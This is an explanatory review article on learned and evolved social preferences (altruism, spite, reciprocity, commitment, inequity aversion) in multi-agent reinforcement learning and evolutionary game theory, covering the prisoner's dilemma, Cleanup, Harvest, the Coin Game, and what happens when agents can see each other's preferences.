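# Learned social preferences in multi-agent reinforcement learning experiments

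## Preferences, behaviour and what agents can see

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment at the same time. Researchers use it to study why individuals often cooperate when they could gain by cheating one another, and why they sometimes harm each other at a loss to themselves. Both are old questions in economics and evolutionary biology. Researchers build a small game in which the agents' interests conflict, let the agents play it many thousands of times, and observe the behaviour the agents learn. Some also change the agents' preferences, and a few let the agents see one another's preferences.

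Do agents that learn together and can see each other's preferences become spiteful, reciprocal or committed? Spite means lowering another's payoff while also lowering one's own, with no later material gain. Reciprocity means cooperating more with those who cooperate than with those who defect. Commitment means holding to a policy that others know about, even when departing from it would bring a higher payoff at the time. In ordinary speech these words describe people's motives, but a trained agent can behave as if it had such a motive without having one.

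### Policies, rewards and dilemmas

A reinforcement learning agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. In most of these experiments the policy is a neural network, whose weights are the policy's parameters. Learning means changing the parameters to increase the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

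*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes extrinsic reward, which an agent receives from the game, from subjective reward, which its learning algorithm optimizes. The two are the same for a selfish agent. An agent has a social preference when its subjective reward also depends on what others receive.

A social dilemma is a game in which individual and joint interests conflict. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, give an exact definition for two players. Cooperative policies are those that maximise the sum of both players' payoffs, and a game is a social dilemma if no pair of cooperative policies is an equilibrium, meaning that at least one player can always do better by deviating. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case.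 The payoffs below are from *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), with the agent's payoff listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Hughes and colleagues call the first temptation greed and the second fear. In a single round, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate, although both players would prefer 3 each to 1 each.

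In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Someone who defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again earns 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. With these payoffs, defecting is worth it only if the next round counts for less than two-thirds as much as the present one (5 > 3 + 3γ, where γ is the weight on the next round).

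Selfish players can therefore benefit from cooperating, but selfish learners rarely learn to do so. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, report that independent learners with random starting policies learn to defect with high probability, even when the game has no fixed end. Each is a naive learner, which improves its own reward while treating the other's policy as fixed. A random policy does not reciprocate cooperation, so defecting against it earns more. Both learners discover this early, and neither gives the other any cooperation to reciprocate. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, points out that the same kind of learner does learn to cooperate if its partner is a fixed tit-for-tat player.

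### The recurring games

In the matrix above, cooperating is a single action. Most of the experiments use grid games, where an agent has to learn which behaviour counts as cooperating. Two of these games, Cleanup and Harvest, appear repeatedly. Hughes and colleagues run both with five players, each of whom sees only a 15-by-15-cell window, and in both games an apple gives a reward of 1.

Cleanup is a public goods problem. Apples grow in a field, but more slowly as waste steadily builds up in a body of water some distance away. At the start of an episode there is too much waste for any apple to grow. At least one agent has to leave the field and clean the water, which earns no reward, while those who stay pick the apples.

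In Harvest, by contrast, cooperating means holding back. Apples regrow only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing a new apple if three or more apples lie within two cells, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one, and no chance if there are none. An agent that picks fast earns more reward immediately but ruins the orchard for everybody. McKee, Gemp and colleagues use a variant called HarvestPatch in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which sets the apples out in separate patches. A patch never regrows after an agent takes its last apple, so the moment of defection is easy to identify.

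Players of both games carry a beam with which they can fine each other. A hit takes 1 unit of reward, the value of one apple, from the user and 50 from the target. In Hughes and colleagues' version, a miss carries no penalty. The games include the beam because costly punishment is important in human dilemmas of this kind, but it is also the obvious way for a spiteful agent to harm others.

The Coin Game, introduced by Lerer and Peysakhovich, has two players and coins in two colours, one for each player. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players grab every coin they can, each can expect about zero, whereas both do well if each keeps to its own colour. The original game lasts about 500 steps on a 5 by 5 board, while Lee and colleagues use 16 steps on a 3 by 3 board whose edges wrap around. In every version,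 taking the other player's coin hurts that player but also earns a point, so a high rate of taking could come from greed, spite or both.

### Three things that go by the name "social"

Researchers describe agents as prosocial, envious, guilty or reciprocal on three quite different grounds.

An experimenter may have written the preference into the reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls this "intrinsic motivation" when the added reward depends only on what other agents earn. Hughes and colleagues add penalties for earning less than others (a simple model of envy) or more than others (a simple model of guilt). McKee and colleagues give each agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the rest. They also borrow two terms from social psychology. The "given matrix" holds the payoffs under the rules of the game, and the "effective matrix" holds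 the same outcomes as a particular player values them.

Suppose an agent values each outcome in the payoff table above at its own payoff plus w times the other player's. At w = 1 it values mutual cooperation at 6, either one-sided outcome at 5 and mutual defection at 2, so it does best to cooperate whatever the other player does. Cooperation becomes the better reply to a defector once w passes 1/4, and to a cooperator once w passes 2/3. At w = −1 the agent cares only about the gap between the two payoffs. It values being the lone defector at 5, being the lone cooperator at −5 and both equal outcomes at 0, so it defects. A selfish agent, with w = 0, also defects. Defection in a single round is therefore not evidence of spite, because a negative weight only strengthens the preference for defection that a selfish agent already has.

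A preference can also arise through selection. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang and colleagues, 2018), agents learn with a fixed added term in their reward, while a slower evolutionary process changes the weights of that term across the population. The experimenters choose what form caring can take and how the population mixes, but they don't decide in advance that the agents will care about each other. The mixing matters a good deal, because evolutionary theory predicts no altruism if individual weights evolve while agents meet at random.

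Finally, an agent with no social preference may still learn a strategy that suggests one. Foerster and colleagues train each agent only on its own reward, using a learning rule that accounts for how the other agent will learn. Two such agents mostly arrive at tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which an observer might well interpret as fair-mindedness.

Some agents don't fit neatly under one of these headings. Baker trains agents that share reward with one another in random proportions, then tests them in the original game without any sharing. At test, the agents no longer have social preferences, but they still follow a strategy they formed while they had them. Lerer and Peysakhovich program their tit-for-tat agent to reciprocate by combining two trained policies, one that maximises the joint reward and one that maximises the agent's own, with a hand-written rule for switching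 between them.

The distinction matters when circumstances change. A selfish agent that reciprocates for the sake of future rounds has no reason to continue once it knows a round is the last. Baker notes that a learner facing tit-for-tat over a fixed number of rounds learns to cooperate until the final step. An agent that gives enough weight to the other's payoff would cooperate in the final step as well.

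### What agents can observe

"Observable" covers at least five things in this literature, and an agent may have any of them without the others.

| What the agent observes about others | What this tells it | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Their actions | How they behave in the situations that have come up | Baker: each player sees both players' last actions in the prisoner's dilemma |
| The rewards they receive | How well they are doing in the game | Hughes and colleagues: every agent sees a running, smoothed record of each player's reward |
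| Their reward function | What they are trying to maximise | Baker: agents get a noisy reading of how much reward each shares with each |
| Their policy or its parameters | What they would do in any situation, including ones that have not come up | Foerster and colleagues: the basic method reads the opponent's parameters |
| Their learning rule | How their policy will change with experience | Foerster and colleagues: the method assumes that the opponent is a naive learner |

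Only the third row describes visible preferences, where agents can observe what others are trying to maximise. Theorists expect visibility to affect which preferences survive, because agents that can see another's preferences treat it differently. This case is also the rarest in practice. Wang and colleagues remark that honest signals of cooperativeness are not normally observable in the dilemmas that deep reinforcement learning researchers study.

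An agent that can see what another player earns (the second row) cannot necessarily see what that player wants (the third). If both players earn 1 in a round of a prisoner's dilemma, the other player may be selfish, spiteful, or a reciprocator retaliating for an earlier defection. The agents of Hughes and colleagues have the same limited view. The record they see adds up rewards from the game, apples and fines, but omits the envy or guilt terms that complete the other agents' subjective rewards. A guilty agent and a selfish agent with equal harvests therefore look identical in it.

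An agent's earnings can also mislead it about its partner's behaviour. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, build agents for games in which players cannot see their partner's actions, such as a game with two fishers on opposite sides of a lake. Their agent tracks only its own accumulated reward, cooperating while that stays above a threshold and defecting when it falls below. This works well in the fishing game. The paper also tests the agent on a version of the video game Pong in which, each time a player scores, the opponent loses 2/p points with probability p and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is the same for every p, but when p is small a defector can go on scoring for a long time before the opponent loses any points, and in short games defectors did exploit the agent. An agent that judged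 each action by its expected effect was not exploited in this way.

An agent's policy cannot be inferred from its reward function, or its reward function from its policy. Two selfish players can settle into permanent defection or lasting cooperation, so knowing that both are selfish is not enough to predict how they will play. A player using tit-for-tat may be selfish or may have a taste for fairness. Seeing an opponent's policy does not by itself lead to cooperation. The naive learners in Lee and colleagues' matrix-game tournaments receive the opponent's policy (or, if the opponent is a network with a longer memory, an approximation that looks back only one round) and use it to work out the best small change to their own, but they ignore the fact that the opponent will change too.

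Some of the information in the table is assumed and some is estimated. Foerster and colleagues assume a learning rule for the opponent, which their agents do not observe. When these agents also have to estimate the opponent's parameters from its actions, they still cooperate in the Coin Game, but less reliably. About 60% of the coins they pick up are their own colour, compared with about 80% when they have direct access to the parameters. In Baker's experiments, each agent has its own level of uncertainty about each relationship, so one player may know fairly well who is on whose side while another is guessing.

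### How to test for each trait

Since the same act can have several causes, each of the three traits needs a situation that rules out the other explanations.

An action is spiteful if an agent gives up reward to harm another and gains nothing from it later. A hit with the beam in Harvest meets the first condition, but the second is harder to meet. If the target learns from the fine to leave the last apples alone, the agent that fired gets back many times the 1 reward it gave up. Beam use also has to be measured late in training. McKee and colleagues found that selfish populations fined each other so often during early trial and error that returns were negative, then stopped as they learned.

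Hughes and colleagues built a small game, Take apples, that comes closer to what is needed. Two players sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer player has a button that removes whatever the richer one has not yet collected. Pressing it brings no apples and takes time. Selfish agents did not press the button, but agents penalised for earning less than others pressed it. This shows harm without material gain, although the agent gives up little by pressing. The game also does not separate envy from a general wish to see others do badly, because the agent with the button always starts out behind. Giving the button to the richer player would separate them, because envy would give that player no reason to press it, while a negative weight on the other's payoff still would.

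Baker measures reciprocity with a simple test. The trained agent plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a partner that always defects and ten against a partner that always cooperates. Its score is the number of times it defects against the first partner minus the number of times it defects against the second. Tit-for-tat scores nine, because it defects nine times against the first and never against the second. Agents that always cooperate or always defect score zero. Testing agents only against copies of themselves would not distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation, since both cooperate with their own copies.

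Lerer and Peysakhovich measure the same thing in rewards instead of actions. Their first measure is how much an agent loses to a defector, compared with what two defectors would get. Their second is how much better off a partner is for cooperating with the agent than for defecting against it, which is the measure a self-interested partner would care about. In the Coin Game, the partner of an unconditional cooperator was 41 points worse off for cooperating, while the partner of their tit-for-tat agent was 33 points better off. Neither measure shows why the agent reciprocates, and an agent that reciprocates only out of self-interest can do as well on both as one with a sense of fairness.

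An agent's commitment to a policy shows when departing from it would earn a higher payoff. Suppose that two players use tit-for-tat and one defects by accident. If the other retaliates, as the policy requires, the two take turns defecting and average 2.5 a round. Forgiving the accident would restore 3 a round, which is better whenever the next round counts for more than two-thirds as much as the present one. A player committed to tit-for-tat retaliates anyway, but one that only seeks the higher payoff forgives, and a partner who knows this can pass off a deliberate defection as an accident whenever it likes.

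The temptation affects a learning agent through training, because each update moves its policy towards whatever has earned reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich removed that temptation for one player in the Coin Game, the Teacher, by freezing its policy, and trained a selfish Learner against it. The Learner learned to exploit a Teacher that always cooperated and to cooperate with one that played their version of tit-for-tat, and both players got higher payoffs in the second case. The Learner found out about the Teacher's policy only by playing against it for a long time.

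## What theory predicts when preferences are visible

Economists have used the indirect evolutionary approach to study which preferences would survive in games where players know each other's preferences from the start. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, credit Güth and Yaari (1992) with the greatest influence on the approach's formal models. Güth and Yaari analysed a simple two-player game with known preferences and found that reciprocity was evolutionarily stable.

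The approach works on two timescales. In the short run, each player has fixed preferences, such as a concern for fairness, a desire for revenge or an interest only in its own earnings, and players reach an equilibrium of the game given those preferences. In the long run, preferences spread or die out depending only on the material payoffs their holders earn. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone has it, the few players with any other preference earn less on average.

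A social preference affects its holder's earnings in two ways, which *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) calls direct and indirect. The direct effect comes through the holder's own choices. It lowers the holder's earnings, because a player who maximises anything other than material payoff will sometimes pass up material payoff. The indirect effect comes through other players, who may treat the holder differently because they know its preference. This can raise the holder's earnings, and if the gain exceeds the direct loss, the preference spreads.

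### A game with numbers

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, studied a game simple enough to solve by hand. Two players each choose a number, x₁ and x₂, and player 1's material payoff is

x₁(m + kx₂ − x₁),

with the same formula, indices swapped, for player 2. The constant m is positive, and k sets how each player's choice affects the other. If k is positive, the game resembles a joint project in which one person's effort makes the other's more productive. If k is negative, it resembles two firms whose output drives down each other's prices.

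Each player i maximises its own payoff plus aᵢ times the other player's, where positive aᵢ is altruism and negative aᵢ is spite. Player 1's best choice is x₁ = (m + k(1 + a₁)x₂)/2, and player 2's has the same form.

To find the stable weight, suppose player 1's weight changes a little, so that x₁ changes a little too. Each unit of x₁ changes player 1's material payoff directly by m + kx₂ − 2x₁, which equals −a₁kx₂ at its best choice. Player 2 sees the new weight and adjusts x₂ by k(1 + a₂)/2 for each unit of x₁, and each unit of x₂ is worth kx₁ to player 1. At a stable weight the two effects cancel. When the players are alike, this gives −a + k(1 + a)/2 = 0, or

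a = k/(2 − k).

The table gives the payoffs for m = 1.

| | k = 0.5 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable weight a | 1/3 (altruism) | −0.2 (spite) |
| Both players selfish | 0.4444 each | 0.1600 each |
| Both players at the stable weight | 0.4688 each | 0.1563 each |
| One at the stable weight, facing a selfish player who sees it | 0.4463, partner 0.4649 | 0.1607, partner 0.1558 |
| One at the stable weight, facing a selfish player who takes it for selfish | 0.4414 | 0.1596 |

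When k = 0.5, a lone altruist among selfish players chooses 0.727, where a selfish player would choose 0.667. If the partner doesn't know it is facing an altruist, this choice lowers the altruist's payoff. If the partner does know, the partner raises its own choice from 0.667 to 0.682, and the altruist earns 0.4463, slightly more than the 0.4444 that two selfish players each earn. The partner earns even more, but altruism still spreads because, in a large population with random matching, the rare altruists nearly always meet selfish players, and selfish players nearly always meet each other. Altruists therefore earn more on average than selfish players, even if they never meet another altruist.

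Selection raises altruism only to a = 1/3, where players recover less than half of the payoff lost to selfishness. Two players with a = 1 would earn 0.5 each, the most that two players making the same choice can earn, but a selfish newcomer facing one of them would earn 0.510.

With k = −0.5, the same logic favours spite. A lone spiteful player chooses 0.421 instead of 0.4, and its selfish partner responds by lowering its own choice to 0.395. The spiteful player then earns 0.1607, more than if it had stayed selfish. Once everyone is spiteful, no one lowers their choice enough for this to work, and each earns 0.1563, less than if all had stayed selfish. A selfish newcomer earns even less, 0.1558, so the population doesn't return to selfishness.

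This preference is spiteful, but it raises the player's own payoff. Against a partner choosing 0.395, the spiteful player would earn slightly more by choosing 0.401 instead of 0.421. It still gains overall because the partner anticipated the choice of 0.421 and responded to it. Spite of this kind is a form of commitment, since a player indifferent to its partner's payoff would earn exactly as much if it had bound itself to choose 0.421.

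If preferences are hidden, other players can't respond to a change in a player's weight. The second term of the equation then disappears, leaving −a = 0, so the only stable weight is a = 0, which is selfishness.

Alger and Weibull recount that Bester and Güth considered only weights from selfishness to full altruism. This range excluded spite, so they reported selfishness as the stable outcome for negative k. Bolle and Possajennikov separately removed the restriction in 2000.

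At least when players are nearly selfish, whether theory predicts altruism or spite depends on how the partner responds, not on whether players help or hurt each other. An altruist does more of whatever benefits its partner and less of whatever harms it. If the partner responds in kind, the altruist gains, either by getting more help or by suffering less harm. Strategic complements, where more from one player makes the other want to do more, therefore favour altruism. Strategic substitutes, where more from one player makes the other want to do less, favour spite. The two factors are hard to tell apart in Bester and Güth's game because k determines both how the partner responds and whether players help or hurt each other.

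### How general the results are

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) extended the argument from one preference to a broad class. In their model, as Alger and Weibull describe it, a player maximises its material payoff plus a "disposition" multiplied by an intensity. The disposition can be nearly any smooth function of both players' choices, and a player with zero intensity is selfish. A selfish player's choice is the best response to its partner's, so a tiny departure barely lowers its payoff, just as the direct effect −akx₂ is zero at a = 0. However, the partner's response can change the player's payoff by an amount proportional to the departure. A small disposition in the right direction therefore raises a player's material payoff in most games where players affect one another. The result requires that players see each other's dispositions, and the simpler version also assumes a single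 equilibrium for each pair.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allowed players to have any preferences in two-player games with finitely many actions. They found that when preferences are observable, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if both players used it. When preferences are unobservable, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which neither player can earn more by changing only its own action. Mutual defection is therefore the only outcome that can be stable in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with unobservable preferences.

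Alger and Weibull use a prisoner's dilemma to show why inefficient outcomes are unstable when preferences are visible. Two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. If everyone starts out selfish, they all defect. Then a few newcomers arrive who value mutual cooperation at 7 instead of 2. They defect against the selfish residents, because cooperating with a defector earns them nothing, but they can cooperate with one another. If they make up a share ε of the population, they average 1 + ε while the residents earn 1. Theorists call this a secret handshake. It is also reciprocity without repeated play, because the newcomers respond to their partner's preferences in a single round.

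This result conflicts with the quadratic game, where neither stable weight is efficient, because the two analyses allow different newcomers. Every player in the quadratic game has a fixed weight on the other's payoff, so no player can treat its own kind differently from everyone else. If the analysis also allows a newcomer that treats residents as they treat each other but plays efficiently with its own kind, neither weight remains stable.

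DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, found a second gap in the quadratic game by adding players who always choose the same number, whatever their partner's preferences, and so can't be pushed into backing down. With these players in the population, neither altruism nor spite is uniquely stable any longer, because a fixed-number player can match the residents' payoffs exactly. If working out a best reply carries even a tiny payoff penalty, the only stable strategy is to play the selfish equilibrium number every time.

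DiGiovanni and colleagues then made players face two versions of the game, with different k, and penalized them for each separate number they had to store. A single weight on the other player's payoff now had an advantage because it gave a reasonable choice in both games. In simulations with ten players, populations returned to altruism or spite, depending on the mix of games. An even mix of k = 0.5 and k = −0.5 produced mild altruism. When one game had k = −0.75 and the other k = 0.05, the first needed to make up only about a tenth of play to turn the population spiteful. They chose a storage penalty that was about the smallest that gave this result. It was 100 to 200 times the penalty for working out best replies, which they admit may look unrealistically large.

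Commitment can also succeed when a player puts no weight on the other's payoff. Alger and Weibull give a hawk–dove game as an example: two hawks get −1 each, a hawk gets 4 against a dove that gets 0, and two doves get 2 each. Selfish players matched with each other play hawk two-thirds of the time and earn 2/3 on average. A newcomer known to always play hawk makes every selfish partner play dove, and earns close to 4 while it is rare. If the only possible types are selfish players, committed hawks and committed doves, a mix of 10/13 hawks and 3/13 selfish players is stable. Everyone in that mix averages 2/13, less than a quarter of what selfish players earned before the hawks arrived.

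Alger and Weibull list three conditions that together protect selfishness: hidden preferences, random matching and a population so large that rare types almost never meet each other. Small populations also allow spite, because hurting a rival can improve a player's relative position. According to Tu and Juang's *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) found that unobservable selfish preferences are stable in a wide range of environments, provided that the groups playing together are small relative to the population.

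In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) measured the direct effect of preferences, when no one can respond to them, across thousands of randomly generated two-action games. Players who maximised their own payoff, and expected either action from their partner with equal probability, earned 6.63 on average against each other. Against the same opponents, altruists, who maximised the sum of the two payoffs, and competitive players, who maximised the difference between them, each earned about 6.3, or about 5% less.

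A prediction that holds when preferences are hidden can fail once players have even a small chance of seeing them. Tu and Juang let each player see its opponents' preferences with probability p and otherwise know only how common each preference is. They give a game of the prisoner's dilemma type in which mutual defection is stable at p = 0 but unstable at any p above 0. Newcomers with different preferences upset it by cooperating when they recognise each other.

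In 2013, Alger and Weibull studied the case where preferences stay hidden but players tend to meet others of their own type. The preference that succeeds combines the player's own payoff with the payoff it would get if its partner made the same choice. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, describe the central result that the weight on the second part equals the degree of assortativity, which measures how much likelier players are to meet their own type than under random matching. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with weight s who faces a cooperator values defecting at 5(1 − s) + s, or 5 − 4s, and cooperating at 3. It therefore prefers to cooperate with a cooperator once s exceeds 1/2, and with a defector once s exceeds 1/3. Because assortment can produce cooperation between players who know nothing about each other, an experiment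 on visibility has to rule it out.

### Mimicry and deception

Models that assume preferences are visible leave out the pressure to fake them. An agent that benefits from being seen as a cooperator would benefit even more from looking like one and defecting. Samuelson raised this objection in 2001, and in 2011 he and Robson added that the signals by which people reveal their feelings must themselves have evolved.

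*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models that pressure. Each player has a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels subtract more from the player's fitness. When players at different levels meet, the more sophisticated one sometimes deceives the other. The deceiver then sees its opponent's preferences perfectly and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. When deception fails, or the players are at the same level, both see each other's preferences.

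When players can deceive each other, in nearly all games where they also have some way to punish each other, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from a one-sided deviation is smaller than the "effective cost of deception". This is the smallest value obtained by dividing the cost of each higher level by the chance that a player at that level deceives one at the lowest level.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain from defecting on a cooperator is 2. Suppose only one higher level is available and it costs 0.5. If it deceives a naive opponent one time in five, the effective cost is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which exceeds the gain, so cooperation is stable. If it works half the time, the effective cost is 1, which is less than the gain, and cooperation breaks down. An experimenter who displays each agent's true reward function sets the chance of deception to zero,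 which is the most favourable case for cooperation.

Heller and Mohlin's result depends on equally sophisticated players always reading each other correctly. Without some group in which preferences are really visible, cooperators could not find one another, so the secret handshake would not work.

A signal that cannot be faked solves the mimicry problem but may create another problem. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who choose an AI system to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for them. One system can only cooperate, while the other allows either action. Each person sees the other's system but not the other's preferences. Some people are selfish, and some are conditional cooperators, who get an added benefit b from mutual cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and b = 3, conditional cooperators could cooperate without the cooperation-only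 system only if they made up at least half the population.

The system makes cooperation possible below that threshold, because no one can choose it and still defect. But selfish people also see who has chosen it, and they earn 5 by defecting against users, who get 0. Because selfish people earn more, their share of the population grows, and demand for the system eventually falls to zero. In some populations with too few conditional cooperators to sustain cooperation without the system, it lowers the conditional cooperators' final share.

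Visible cooperation succeeds in the secret handshake because the newcomers defect when they see a selfish partner. It fails here because users of the cooperation-only system have given up that response. In Ao and Wu's model, making these users' commitment harder to see even helps conditional cooperators survive, since people stop adopting the system sooner and selection against conditional cooperators ends while their share of the population is higher.

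### Choosing partners

Ao and Wu also let people refuse to play after seeing the other side's system. In one equilibrium, everybody adopts the cooperation-only system and refuses to play with anyone who hasn't. Selfish and cooperative people then earn the same, so selection between them stops. Other equilibria favour selfish people even when refusal is allowed.

Wang and Wu let players choose their partners. A matching is stable when each pair has an agreement that neither member wants to break and no two players would both be strictly better off leaving their partners for each other. Selfish players can get stuck in inefficient agreements. Players who care only about the joint payoff avoid that but accept bad splits, so others exploit them. When preferences are visible, two other kinds of preference do at least as well as any competitor. "Morally constrained selfish" players insist on an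 efficient outcome, then seek the largest share they can get. "Parochial efficient" players value only interactions with their own type and maximise the joint payoff in those interactions.

When preferences are hidden, only parochial preferences keep their advantage in general. A morally constrained selfish player who leaves a bad match can't be sure the new partner is its own type, and a different type might accept the offer and then behave badly. Parochial players get nothing from other types anyway, so this risk doesn't deter them. Wang and Wu therefore find that efficient cooperation can last among players who can't see each other's preferences, as long as they can leave a match.

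Their results also count against the type of preference used in the quadratic game. Caring about one's own payoff plus *a* times the other's, with *a* between 0 and 1, is the same as giving weight 1 − *a* to one's own payoff and *a* to the joint payoff. Wang and Wu show that every such mixture does worse than some competitor in at least one game. If selection in an experiment can adjust only this weight, it can't produce the preferences that succeed in their model.

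### Predictions a learning experiment could check

DiGiovanni and colleagues conjecture that their analysis may apply to reinforcement learning, because training updates policies according to reward much as selection changes a population according to payoffs. Penalties on complexity and the tendency of neural networks towards simple functions could both favour a single weight over many separate habits. The conjecture depends on agents facing a variety of related games. Testing the theory also requires a way to adjust preferences according to material payoffs, which ordinary training on a fixed reward function lacks.

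The most direct test would run the quadratic game twice under the same selection process, showing agents each other's weights in one run and hiding them in the other. With k = 0.5, the average weight should settle near 1/3 in the visible run and near 0 in the hidden run. Matching has to be random in both, or assortment could produce altruism in the hidden run as well. With k = −0.5, visibility should push the average weight to about −0.2 and slightly lower everyone's payoff. A lone altruist or spiteful player earns only about 0.4% more than selfish players, so noise in training could easily hide this advantage.

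The indirect effect is easier to test separately, by holding one agent's weight and behaviour fixed and changing only what its partner sees. In the k = −0.5 game, a selfish partner that learns the agent is spiteful should reduce its choice from 0.4 to about 0.395. If partners ignore the information, the theory gives no reason for social preferences to spread, and any that do must have another cause. Agents could also learn a partner's preferences through long play, but this would test learning from behaviour as well as the response to a visible preference.

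Separating complements from substitutes would require changing the game so that agents harm each other but each does more of the harmful action when the other does. The theory predicts altruism in that game, while an explanation based only on harm predicts spite.

To reciprocate, agents should need preferences that can depend on their partner's type. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with visible preferences, agents with such preferences should come to cooperate with each other and defect against selfish agents. Agents that can only commit to cooperating with everyone should decline relative to selfish ones, unless they can refuse to play. If agents can give up some payoff to display a false preference, cooperation should break down once the payoff given up, divided by the chance of being believed, falls below the gain from defecting on a cooperator.

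## Experiments that give agents a social preference

In most experiments with learning agents, the experimenter writes a social preference into the reward, trains agents on it, and compares them with selfish agents in the same game. These experiments don't test which preferences would survive, which is the subject of evolutionary models. Researchers have mainly used two kinds of preference, inequity aversion and social value orientation (SVO). Inequity aversion penalises an agent for gaps between its own reward and other agents' rewards. SVO represents an agent's preferred division of reward between itself and others as an angle.

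### Envy and guilt as penalties

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed their model of inequity aversion in 1999, and economists have since used it to explain how people behave in laboratory games about sharing, trust and public goods. In a game with N players, a player i who receives rᵢ has the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N − 1)) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other players j. The first sum adds up how far other players are ahead, and α is the weight of envy. The second adds up how far they are behind, and β is the weight of guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, although Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed.

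For two players, *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) reduces the formula to (1 + α)rᵢ − αrⱼ for a player who is behind and (1 − β)rᵢ + βrⱼ for a player who is ahead. The same player therefore puts a negative weight on the other's payoff when behind and a positive weight on it when ahead. At α = 5, a player who is behind would give up as much as five-sixths of an apple to destroy one of the other player's apples. The paper keeps β below 1, so a player never gains by throwing away its own reward just to shrink its lead.

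This switch can produce reciprocity within a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an inequity-averse player values defecting on a cooperator at 5 − 5β and mutual cooperation at 3, so it prefers to cooperate with a cooperator once β exceeds 2/5. It values cooperating with a defector at −5α and mutual defection at 1, so it always defects against a defector. No fixed weight on the other player's payoff gives this pattern in this game, because cooperating with a cooperator requires a weight above 2/3, and a weight that high also makes the player cooperate with a defector. The inequity-averse player must know what its partner will do, however, and two such players can still get stuck in mutual defection.

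The formula compares final payoffs, but Cleanup and Harvest last for 1,000 steps and rewards arrive at different times. If agents compared rewards one step at a time, anyone who had just eaten an apple would look rich for a moment and poor again immediately afterwards. Hughes and colleagues therefore keep a smoothed record of each player's reward,

eⱼᵗ = γλeⱼᵗ⁻¹ + rⱼᵗ,

where γ is the discount factor and λ helps set how quickly old rewards fade. Every agent observes all the records. An agent's subjective reward at step t is

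uᵢᵗ = rᵢᵗ − (α/(N − 1)) Σ max(eⱼᵗ − eᵢᵗ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ max(eᵢᵗ − eⱼᵗ, 0).

The published equation has a slip in one index of the last term, which should compare the agent's own record with the others'.

Suppose an agent's record is 2 and the other four agents' records are 4, 4, 1 and 0. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the weights that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, the envy penalty is (5/4)(2 + 2) = 5.0 and the guilt penalty is (0.05/4)(1 + 2) = 0.0375. If the agent has both aversions and has just eaten an apple, its subjective reward for that step is 1 − 5.0375, or about −4.04.

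Even a guilt penalty of 0.0375 can matter, because the agent incurs it again at every step until the record fades. When an agent that is ahead of everyone eats another apple, the extra penalty is β at the first step, βγλ at the next, and so on, adding up to β/(1 − γλ) if it stays ahead. With β = 0.05, this total cancels half the value of the apple when γλ = 0.9 and all of it when γλ = 0.95.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

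Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Selfish agents solved neither game. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents kept the water clean enough for a large collective return, with two of the five consistently doing most of the cleaning. Envy did not improve the results in Cleanup. In Harvest, five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones, but one envious agent in a group of five was enough to make the harvest sustainable.

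The envious agent achieved this by fining those who overharvested. Each fine wiped out reward worth 51 apples, so although the group ate many more apples than a selfish group, it lost a large part of the gain. Hughes and colleagues compare this with laboratory experiments in which people also spend heavily on punishing each other.

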